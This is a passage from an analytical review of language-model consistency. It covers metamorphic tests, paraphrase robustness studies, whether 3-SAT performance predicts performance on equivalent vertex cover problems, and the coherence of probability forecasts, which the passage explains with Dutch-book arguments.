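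False alarms weaken the bound on the error rate. If a share d of all tests show conflicts and a share v are false alarms, only d − v of the tests show real conflicts, and the bound falls from d/2 to (d − v)/2. With d = 18% and 38% of the conflicts false, v is about 7% and the bound is between 5% and 6%. This figure is rough, because the researchers read equal numbers of conflicts for each combination of model, task and relation. About a third of the source answers were wrong by the datasets' labels, so the conflicts revealed only a small part of the errors.

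An average also hides large differences between relations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that ran these tests and reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A developer could therefore start with the relations that have proved reliable for similar tasks. The tool can also discard a test if the altered text or the answers break conditions set for the relation. Even a small change to the text can reveal a real fault. In one example, a passage said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after the tool added some spaces to the text.

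In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) reduce the influence of badly damaged texts by multiplying each relation's violation rate by a score for how similar the altered texts are to the originals. A relation with a violation rate of 33% and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one with a violation rate of 68% and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This works for typing errors, but similarity is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has stayed the same. Changing "before" to "after" can reverse the answer to a question while leaving nearly all of its text intact.

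An invalid relation can also hide a fault. If a careless paraphrase changes the correct answer, a model that overlooks the change gives the same answer twice and passes. Zheng and colleagues note that a relation that is too weak misses important failures, while one that is too strong produces false alarms. They also warn that language models, which researchers now use to propose relations, often suggest plausible ones that are wrong. Using these models saves work in writing relations but adds work in checking them.

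A person can often do that checking without knowing the answer to either question. Seeing that two chess positions are mirror images, or that two questions about an election mean the same thing, takes far less skill than evaluating the position or predicting the result. But someone still has to read each pair, and Cho and colleagues could do this for fewer than 1,000 of their 561,267 tests.

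## Do language models give the same answer when a question is reworded?

Rewording a question usually changes a language model's average accuracy by only a few percentage points. It changes individual answers much more often, but the newly wrong answers and the newly right ones mostly cancel out in the average. Researchers disagree about how many of these changes come from a weakness in the model and how many come from the testing method.

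In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. For example, a model should complete "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." with the same television network. BERT-large gave matching answers to 61% of such pairs. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as colons, spaces and capital letters, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was only 7.5 points.

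### Stable averages, unstable answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and from small to medium-sized open models. They used between 152 and 1,129 questions from each of four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). They made the paraphrases in four steps:

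1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times, following hints such as changing the order of the clauses or using a polite tone.
2. A filter removed any version that shared at least 80% of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checked that both versions asked for the same information, and another model checked that each implied the other.
4. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

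The models answered with deterministic decoding, which picks the most probable next token every time, so random sampling could not cause a flip.

Average accuracy over all wordings mostly differed from accuracy on the original wording by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But for up to 23.3% of questions, the most common verdict across wordings differed from the verdict on the original, and up to 47.6% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts. Both maximums, 23.3% and 47.6%, come from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, the most common verdict differed from the original on 3% to 14% of questions, and 8% to 30% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts, depending on the dataset.

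GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA show how the measures differ.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Right answers to the original wording | 76.3% |
| Average | Right answers over all wordings | 73.7% |
| Majority | Questions for which "right" is the most common verdict | 75.1% |
| Any | Questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 85.7% |
| All | Questions answered correctly in every wording | 58.5% |

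GPT-4.1 was right in some wordings and not in others for 27% of the questions. The majority figure is still close to the original one because changes in opposite directions nearly cancel. Of the questions that the model got right in their original wording, 5.8% were no longer right by majority (4.4% of all questions), while 13.5% of the others became right (3.2% of all questions).

On the two factual datasets, a model could also decline to answer, so some conflicts don't involve a right answer. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting verdicts on 47% of the SimpleQA sets, but it answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly in at least one wording. Nearly all its conflicts were therefore between wrong answers and refusals.

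The "any" and "all" measures also depend on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each of ten wordings correctly, it would get all ten right for only 35% of questions and at least one right for practically every question. A study with more wordings will therefore report a wider gap between the two measures, even if its models are equally stable.

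### Scores fall, but rankings mostly hold

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues describe a larger test with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered the originals and the paraphrases. On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for 70% to 85% of the questions.

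Accuracy usually fell on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, 28 models did worse and one did better. The order of the models changed much less. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that a single kind of change to the prompts, such as adding typos, altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. This can happen even when the rankings mostly agree, because one swapped pair is enough to alter a ranking. Among 34 models there are 561 pairs, so even a τ of 0.9 allows about 28 swaps. An evaluator can probably trust a large difference between two models but not a small one.

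Lunardi and colleagues also found that among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. A likely reason is that some of the smaller models always chose the same option number and so, like Elazar and colleagues' baseline, never contradicted themselves. Four of the smaller models had the same scores as each other on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as they would if all four always chose the same option number.

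### Which rewordings cost the most

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tried more drastic changes. They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording, 99.2% right in at least one wording, and only 38.2% right in all of them. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between the last two measures averaged 74.7 points.

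The damage depended heavily on the kind of rewording:

- Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions turned 48.9% of right answers into wrong ones.
- Rewriting it as a programming task spoiled 41.2% of right answers, but also corrected 21.6% of wrong ones.
- Telling it as a story spoiled 27.9%.
- Adding whitespace spoiled 11.7%.

The most harmful changes were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Rewordings that more than doubled a problem's length turned 34.7% of right answers wrong, compared with 19.6% for those that kept it at roughly its original length.

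Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models depend most on wording, because these models lose far more right answers than they gain. Much of this imbalance follows from their high starting scores. Phi-4, for example, could lose up to 93.4 points on GSM8K but gain at most 6.6. Guessing also inflates the best-case scores on multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed independently among four options in 20 wordings would be right at least once 99.7% of the time, so a weak model's high best-case score on MMLU is poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

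### Memorised questions and faulty paraphrases

Memorisation may cause some flips. If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer only when the wording is familiar. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points, and suggested memorisation as a partial explanation.

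Memorisation should make the original wording easier than the others, so it can't explain why many wrong answers become right when a question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues therefore reject memorisation as the only cause of changed answers. It may still explain some of the right answers that become wrong. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing benchmarks of different ages, since older questions have had more time to enter training data. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation of −0.33 was not statistically significant.

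A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. Navarro Carranza inspected some paraphrases and found that a few had added or left out information. Thakur and colleagues used language models to check for this and didn't compare the models' verdicts with human ones. In one of their examples, the original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. The part of the reworded version that they print asks how much thinner the third book is than the second but gives no measurements. Phi-4's response was that the problem gave too little information. If the full version also lacks the measurements, that response was correct and the error was in the paraphrase.

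Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can affect the results. On GSM8K, people disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs, and GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by 4.3 points, so faulty paraphrases could account for the whole drop. They distort the "all" measure even more. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has eight, about a third of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase.

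Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. They conclude that the overall pattern stayed the same. But the share of questions whose majority verdict differed from the original verdict fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and halved for GPT-4.1-mini, while it rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen-3 0.6B. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to cause a substantial part of the strong models' changed verdicts on this dataset, but few of the weakest model's.

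### Grading errors and random variation

Some apparent changes in a model's answers come from the grading method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and reworded the instructions around them in 12 ways. One common grading method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the possible options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 versions. When another language model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a point.

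Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of grading. Their human check supports this for averages but not for individual answers. People graded answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict in all 12 versions. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a language model used for grading may also be sensitive to wording, so evaluators need to measure that too.

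Models also vary from run to run, as Cho and colleagues found when they repeated their failed metamorphic tests. Deterministic decoding prevents random sampling, but if two answers are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt may still change which one the model gives. In Thakur and colleagues' study, adding whitespace to arithmetic problems turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, even though it didn't change the problems' meaning. This gives a rough idea of how many answers could flip after almost any change.

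Romanou and colleagues divided the variation between right and wrong answers into a part due to the questions' difficulty and a part due to changes in the prompt. Prompt changes accounted for up to half of the total. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from variation between runs.

### How to separate the causes

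Suppose a model gets a question right in 70% of runs, whatever the wording. If we ask the question once in each of ten wordings, we should expect about seven right answers and three wrong ones, which looks as if the answer depends on the wording. If we ask it ten times in each wording, we should expect about seven right answers for every wording. But if the wording decides the answer, we might get ten right answers for each of seven wordings and none for the other three.

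Repeated runs deal with only one of the possible causes. A design that separates all of them needs four controls.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Memorised questions | Write new questions and choose at random which wording counts as the original |
| Changed meaning | Ask people to answer each paraphrase without seeing the original |
| Grading errors | Have people grade a sample of answers in every wording |
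| Run-to-run variation | Ask each wording several times with the same settings |

Flips that remain under all four controls are good evidence that the model's answer depends on the wording. The large accuracy studies above each use only some of these controls.

Two studies of models' opinions and choices show how to handle variation between runs. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures this variation by asking each question in one wording with ten random seeds, and separately measures the effect of wording with 30 versions of the prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things a model would attend to first, such as a watercolour painting or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. The researchers ran each of 262 paraphrases four times and compared the answers with those to the original prompts. The results support robustness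 to these paraphrases but don't establish it for every rewording.

### What has changed in newer models

Formatting has a much smaller effect on the strongest models. Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with extra characters such as spaces and quotation marks, similar to the formatting changes in Sclar and colleagues' study. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.9 and GPT-5's by 0.8.

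Progress on paraphrases is less even. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points. It lowered the score of GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points, a larger drop than for any of the older open models in the same test. Changes to individual words, such as typos and split words, lowered scores more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

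Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make answers more consistent across rewordings. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B got right in every wording from 44% to 70%. But on SimpleQA, the share of questions whose majority verdict differed from the original verdict rose from 15% to 21%. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a study of models that score behaviour against a written instruction, reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the instruction's wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

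Typing errors still lower the accuracy of newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, a larger drop than in its standard mode. Typing errors can hide information that a paraphrase would keep, so this result doesn't show how the model handles rewordings without typos. None of these accuracy studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

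### Training and self-made paraphrases

Developers can train a model to be more consistent. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT extra training that penalized different answers to paraphrases of the same question. BERT became more consistent, even on kinds of fact that weren't in the extra training, but it was still far from perfectly consistent. Developers also need to check that accuracy doesn't fall, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would avoid the penalty.

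Ordinary training on instructions gives models practice with many phrasings, but according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), these models still do worse on valid phrasings that they didn't see in training.

A user can also ask a model to paraphrase a question before answering it. Faghih and colleagues tried this with seven models on part of SimpleQA, and six gave more right answers. But several also declined fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. The last column of the table leaves out the questions that the model declined.

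| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |

Faghih and colleagues see the gains as a sign that paraphrasing helps models retrieve knowledge they already have. For GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 8B, a simpler explanation is that the new prompt made them guess more often. GPT-4.1's small gain came with almost no extra wrong answers, so it is better evidence for the method. GPT-4o gave fewer answers, and fewer right ones, but the answers it gave were more reliable.

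Another option is to ask the question in several wordings and take a majority vote. Faghih and colleagues' main results, which use paraphrases by GPT-4.1-mini, suggest how well this might work. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was right 89.7% of the time on average across wordings, while the majority vote was right for 93.6% of questions. That is no better than the 94.0% it scored with the original wording, but ordinary users don't start with a carefully edited benchmark question. A vote protects them against one unlucky wording or faulty paraphrase. It doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 was right 7.1% of the time on average, and the majority vote was right for only 6.8% of questions.

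## Does solving a problem in one representation predict solving an equivalent one?

Translating a 3-SAT formula into a network tests whether a model's skill depends on how a problem is written. This is a much harder test than a paraphrase, which leaves most of the question intact, because only the correct answer stays the same. In the satisfiability study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 79% of matched pairs of formulas with 25 variables, but only about 27% of the same pairs when they were presented as vertex cover questions. Guessing would solve up to 25% of pairs on average.

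### Pairs that differ by one edit

Most of the 12 models in the study tend to call a formula satisfiable (solvable) whether or not it is. Ordinary accuracy can hide this habit, since nearly all random formulas with few conditions per variable do have a solution. So the researchers built pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite answers:

1. Generate random formulas with 3.5 to 4 conditions per variable, and keep only those that the solver MiniSat finds unsatisfiable.
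2. Make one small edit. Reverse an alternative, put a different variable in its place, or delete a condition.
3. Stop when MiniSat finds that the edited formula has a solution.

For example, no guest list satisfies all four of these conditions: "Ann or Ben comes", "Ann comes or Ben stays away", "Ann stays away or Ben comes", and "Ann or Ben stays away". If we reverse Ben's part of the last condition, it becomes "Ann stays away or Ben comes", and all four conditions hold if both guests come.

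The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which the model gets both formulas right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right half the time but has an ADR of 0. A model that answers "satisfiable" at random with probability p has an expected ADR of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

ADR is stricter than accuracy, so a lower score isn't always informative. On a set of graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that accuracy overstates its reasoning. But a model that is right 77% of the time on each half of a pair, with independent errors, would have an ADR of 0.77², or about 0.59. ADR is more useful for biased models. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy near 0.5 on the paired formulas, and many had an ADR below 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 expected from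 tossing a coin for each answer.

Even GPT-5's ADR fell to 0.35 at 50 variables, where it finished only about a fifth of its runs within the time limit. On 2-SAT, where each condition offers two alternatives and a fast algorithm exists, it still did well at 50 variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't explain the drop.

### The same pairs as networks and packing problems

The researchers translated the pairs into vertex cover questions and into a packing problem, which asks whether objects fit into a three-dimensional space under certain placement rules. The first two rows of the table pool all the models' answers.

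| | Vertex cover | 3D packing |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the formula | 75.3% | 80.2% |
| When the answers differed, the formula's was right | 73% | 53% |
| Advantage of formulas in accuracy | 11 points | 1 point |

The last row follows from the other two, because exactly one of two conflicting answers is right. For vertex cover, the advantage is 24.7% × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 11 points. The study's abstract reports higher agreement, over 80%, but that figure is for most of the models individually.

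### Agreement that comes from bias

Suppose a model says "satisfiable" 85% of the time in each format, and its answers in the two formats are otherwise unrelated. It gives the same answer with probability

0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%,

which is almost the observed figure for vertex cover. A rate of 89% gives 80.4%, about the figure for packing. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that bias alone could produce this much agreement.

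Pooling makes the figures harder to interpret. If one model always outputs "satisfiable" and another picks either answer with equal probability, the first model's answers match across formats 100% of the time and the second's 50%, for a pooled rate of 75%. A fairer measure would use each model's share of "satisfiable" answers in each format to calculate the agreement expected by chance, then report only the excess. Cohen's kappa divides that excess by the largest excess possible. In the 85% example, an observed rate of 75.3% would give a kappa of 0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement.

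GPT-5's scores also limit how often its answers could have agreed across the two formats. At 25 variables, it got both answers right for 79% of the pairs as formulas and for about 27% as networks. If it answered the same pairs in both formats, at least 52% of them were fully right as formulas but not as networks. At least one of the two answers in each of those pairs changed with the format, so at least 26% of all its answers conflicted and at most 74% agreed. At this size, the best model in the study was therefore less consistent than a model that always answers "satisfiable".

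### What the 3-SAT score predicts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance on 3-SAT predicts performance on problems that 3-SAT reduces to. The ranking of models gives this some support. GPT-5 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek's reasoning model did well on small vertex cover questions, and both were among the better models on 3-SAT formulas. Most of the others scored near chance on vertex cover, so there was little variation in their scores to predict.

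The 3-SAT score did not predict the level of performance. With 70 pairs per size, each score has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.27 is far too large to be due to chance. The vertex cover results fit the researchers' weaker hypothesis that a model's 3-SAT score caps its score elsewhere. But a cap of 0.79 allows any score from 0 to 0.79, so someone planning to use GPT-5 on networks would learn almost nothing from it.

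Theory doesn't support the prediction either. By the direction rule, this translation transfers success only from vertex cover to 3-SAT, and only for a predictor composed with the translation.

### Translation makes the question longer

The vertex cover version of a formula is also much longer. Textbooks use two forms of the reduction. One links contradictory alternatives directly, as in the earlier example with the host. The other adds two linked nodes for each variable, such as "Ann comes" and "Ann stays away", and links each corner of a triangle to the node with the same label. The table compares their sizes for a random formula with 25 variables and 100 conditions, about the size at which GPT-5 scored 0.79.

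| | Formula | Network, direct links | Network, extra nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables or nodes | 25 | 300 | 350 |
| Conditions or links | 100 | about 1,200 | 625 |
| Names in the full list | 300 | about 2,400 | 1,250 |
| Length of a proposed solution | 25 values | 200 nodes | 225 nodes |

A list of the network's links is thus four to eight times as long as the formula. Whenever the models answered yes, they also had to write out a cover, listing about 200 nodes instead of 25 values. The extra length alone could explain part of the drop.

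Researchers could separate the two causes with a control that pads each formula to the length of its network, since repeating some of a formula's conditions makes it longer without changing its answer. If GPT-5 still scored about 0.79 on the padded formulas, length would not be the problem. They would also need to ask for equally long solutions in both formats.

### Smaller changes of form

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, rewrote only the rules of each problem and kept the facts and the question fixed. For instance, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" becomes "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club". They also used double negatives and De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both" into "at least one is not". When different steps of a problem used different rewrites, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1%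 and 37.5% of their answers, about 20 points more than between two runs on the original text. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail to recognise equivalence, and that the rewritten problems are not just harder. When they compared two rewritten versions, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They reason that if difficulty were the cause, most changes would be from right to wrong. The similar rates rule out one version being much harder than the other, but both could be harder than the original. If a model erred independently on 15% of questions in each version, 12.75% of its answers would change in each direction. The run-to-run comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because it used the original text, on which the models may be more consistent.

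The choice of format can matter even more. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) presents the same logic circuits in 15 formats and finds that accuracy differs by an order of magnitude between the best and the worst. It also finds that the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, averaged over each text, form 15 clusters, one per format. The accuracy gap is better evidence than the clusters that format limits what the model can do. The paper treats the clusters as direct evidence of this, which seems too strong, because texts made of different symbols would probably form clusters anyway, and a model could have such clusters and still answer every format equally well.

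A model can also judge the same logical step differently depending on where it appears. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs that a program could check. The models, even the best ones, often wrote false steps that they rejected when asked about them in isolation.

Training a model on one problem format may not improve its performance on others. *SATQuest* (2025) rewards models for correct answers to logic problems, which a conventional solver can verify. This training substantially improved performance on the targeted tasks and carried over to more complex problems, but models still had difficulty adapting to other formats.

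Liu and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on form by giving the model a decision diagram along with the text. Such a diagram tests the variables in a fixed order and merges identical parts, so all equivalent formulas produce the same diagram. The resulting models were more consistent and did better on unfamiliar logical forms. A predictor given only the diagram would be perfectly consistent. But this can't be a shortcut for 3-SAT, because the diagram of an unsatisfiable formula is a single node marked "no", so building it already solves the problem.

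### When restating a problem helps

A change of representation can also make a problem easier. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model restate 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming without seeing the answers. Some restatements listed the intermediate goals, some recast the task as another kind of reasoning, such as planning or verification, and some removed the story. Eight models then attempted every version with the same prompt.

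Their accuracy on the original statements ranged from 43.7% to 63.6%. It rose to between 80.0% and 86.4% when a problem counted as solved if they solved any version of it. These higher scores are a ceiling, like the best-case scores for paraphrases, and part of the rise comes from more attempts. But extra attempts at the original statement raised accuracy much less.

The effect of restating a problem is partly predictable from the problem's type, but GPT-4o's unaided judgement was a poor guide to it. The researchers noted which kind of restatement worked for which type of problem, turned this into a fixed rule, and applied the rule to another 1,064 problems. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points on the problems selected for restatement under the rule. When GPT-4o chose without the rule, restating a similar share of the problems lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while choosing at random raised it by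 0.8.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Tests that alter mathematics problems often change both the wording and the numbers. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built one such test, GSM-Symbolic, by turning school arithmetic questions into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Models handled new names better than new numbers. In a related test, the researchers added an irrelevant remark that sounded relevant. One problem about someone picking kiwis over three days mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

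Changing the names in a question or adding irrelevant remarks leaves the correct answer unchanged, so these changes are reformulations, but changing the numbers makes a new question. If a model gets 20 × 10 right and 27 × 13 wrong, its answers don't contradict each other, and the second product is also harder. To test for memorisation, we have to compare the published question with many others drawn from the same template. If a model does better on the published version than on nearly all the draws with equally easy numbers, it was probably trained on that version.

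Restating a problem in different units can change the problem. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) tests whether language models can convert written problems into formal constraints for a solver. No model produced a valid schedule for either altered version of a car-production problem. The paper suggests that the models failed because capacities were given as percentages, which most published versions don't use. But "at most 33% of cars" is a different rule from "at most one car in any three in a row", because it allows several such cars to follow each other, so swapping one for the other changes which schedules are valid.

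*Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the mathematical structure of its story problems fixed while varying their language. It tests every combination of representation, model and way of interacting with the model. This design can show whether a wording is harder in general or only for one model under one kind of prompt.

### Similar wording, different difficulty

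Unlike the vertex cover experiment, which rewords the same problem, the benchmark *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) keeps the wording and changes the problem. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives that have fast algorithms. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no linked nodes match is NP-complete, but with two colours it is easy. Other pairs include 3-SAT with 2-SAT, and scheduling on several machines with scheduling on one.

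Models had to write a Python program for each problem that passed every test. To stop them from relying on textbook phrases, another model rewrote each problem up to ten times, stopping once four code-writing models failed to solve it. It could change the setting, hide the usual terms or add true but irrelevant constraints, much as in the altered arithmetic problems. Automatic checks had to confirm that the answer stayed the same. This produced 2,114 problem statements. The first three rows of the table cover all of them, and the last two compare only the original and final versions of each problem.

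| | Fast relative | NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 63.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.5% | 21.2% |
| Original wording, 12 models | 86.0% | 61.4% |
| Final rewrite, 12 models | 56.4% | 41.9% |

A model's score on an easy problem does little to predict its score on a related hard one. Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easy problems (75.5% against 76.4%) but scored far lower on the NP-complete ones (21.2% against 39.3%). Scores were lower on the NP-complete problems in 137 of the 144 combinations of model and problem family.

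Slow programs explain little of this gap. When Sayeedi and colleagues raised the time limit from one second to ten, accuracy on the NP-complete problems rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Crashes caused 44.1% of the failed tests on these problems, and nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or cut-off code. So the benchmark mostly measures whether a model can write a correct program for a harder problem, and doesn't isolate the ability to recognise which problems have fast algorithms.

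The last two rows concern equivalent statements. Rewriting lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on the easy problems and 19.5 on the hard ones, which Sayeedi and colleagues see as a sign that models partly rely on familiar phrasing. Because the rewriting continued until four other models failed, an ordinary rewording would probably lower accuracy less. Human reviewers found that 20 of 480 sampled rewrites had changed the task or introduced an error, and the researchers removed those. If the unchecked rewrites are faulty at the same rate, about 70 more have such problems.

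### Letting a program do the translation

If a model does badly in one format and well in another, the obvious remedy is to tell it to translate. Just reminding it that the formats are equivalent isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues put the rules of logical replacement in the prompt, accuracy on the rewritten problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

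A model can make mistakes when it writes out the translation itself. Suppose it converts a formula into a network with 1,200 links and gets each link right 99.9% of the time. If its errors are independent, the whole network is right only 30% of the time. If a short program does the translation instead, it makes no such errors, and the guarantees for composed predictors apply.

*Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) provides such programs in a library of 265 coded reductions between 190 types of problem. An AI agent can call them. For 129 of the types, a chain of reductions leads to integer linear programming, which has good conventional solvers. The task there is to choose whole numbers that minimize a linear function while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. In a case study, an agent received an everyday description of the maximum cut problem, which is to split a network's nodes into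 two groups with as many links as possible between them. With the library, the agent picked the right reduction every time.

Even with a library, the agent still has to recognise the problem and state it correctly. In *When Words Change the Model*, replacing boxes with advertisement panels made little difference to the constraints that models wrote. But rewording had a larger effect on a scheduling problem about secret shoppers. In the original version, only GPT-4 left out the rule that each worker must get different visitors. When officers replaced the shoppers, models failed because they left out that rule. Without it, a perfect solver could satisfy every constraint it received and still send the same officer to the same worker twice.

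## Are probability forecasts coherent across logically related questions?

A formula and the network made from it have the same answer, so conflicting answers are easy to spot. Probabilities for different events can also conflict, even when each looks reasonable by itself. Forecasts are coherent if a single probability distribution over outcomes could produce all of them. Language models often give incoherent forecasts, and we can measure the conflict before we know what happened.

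### The laws and the bets behind them

| Law | Condition | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain 0.6, no rain 0.5 |
| Equivalence | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | "It will rain" 0.6, "there will be rain" 0.7 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | Winning by 5 points 0.5, winning by 1 point or more 0.4 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Rain 0.3, wind 0.7, both 0.4 |
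| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Rain 0.5, delays if it rains 0.4, rain and delays 0.3 |

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and will buy or sell tickets at those prices. Each ticket pays 1 if its event happens. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each for 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 0.10 whether or not it rains. Traders use the term arbitrage for a set of bets that makes a profit in every outcome, and philosophers call it a Dutch book.

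A bettor can also make a guaranteed gain of 0.10 from the forecasts in the last row. The bettor sells a ticket on "rain and delays" for 0.30, buys 0.4 of a ticket on rain for 0.20, and buys a ticket on "delays if it rains" for 0.40, which the forecaster refunds if it stays dry. The bettor gains 0.10 whether it stays dry, rains with delays, or rains without delays.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that forecasts are incoherent exactly when such bets exist. Measuring how incoherent they are requires a limit on the stakes, because doubling every bet would otherwise double the gain. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to 1. In the rain example, the bettor stakes one half on each ticket and gains 0.05.

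They show that this gain equals the distance from the original forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Here the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.55 and 0.45. The true chances are also coherent, so at least one of the original forecasts must be off by 0.05 or more.

### Testing forecasters with related questions

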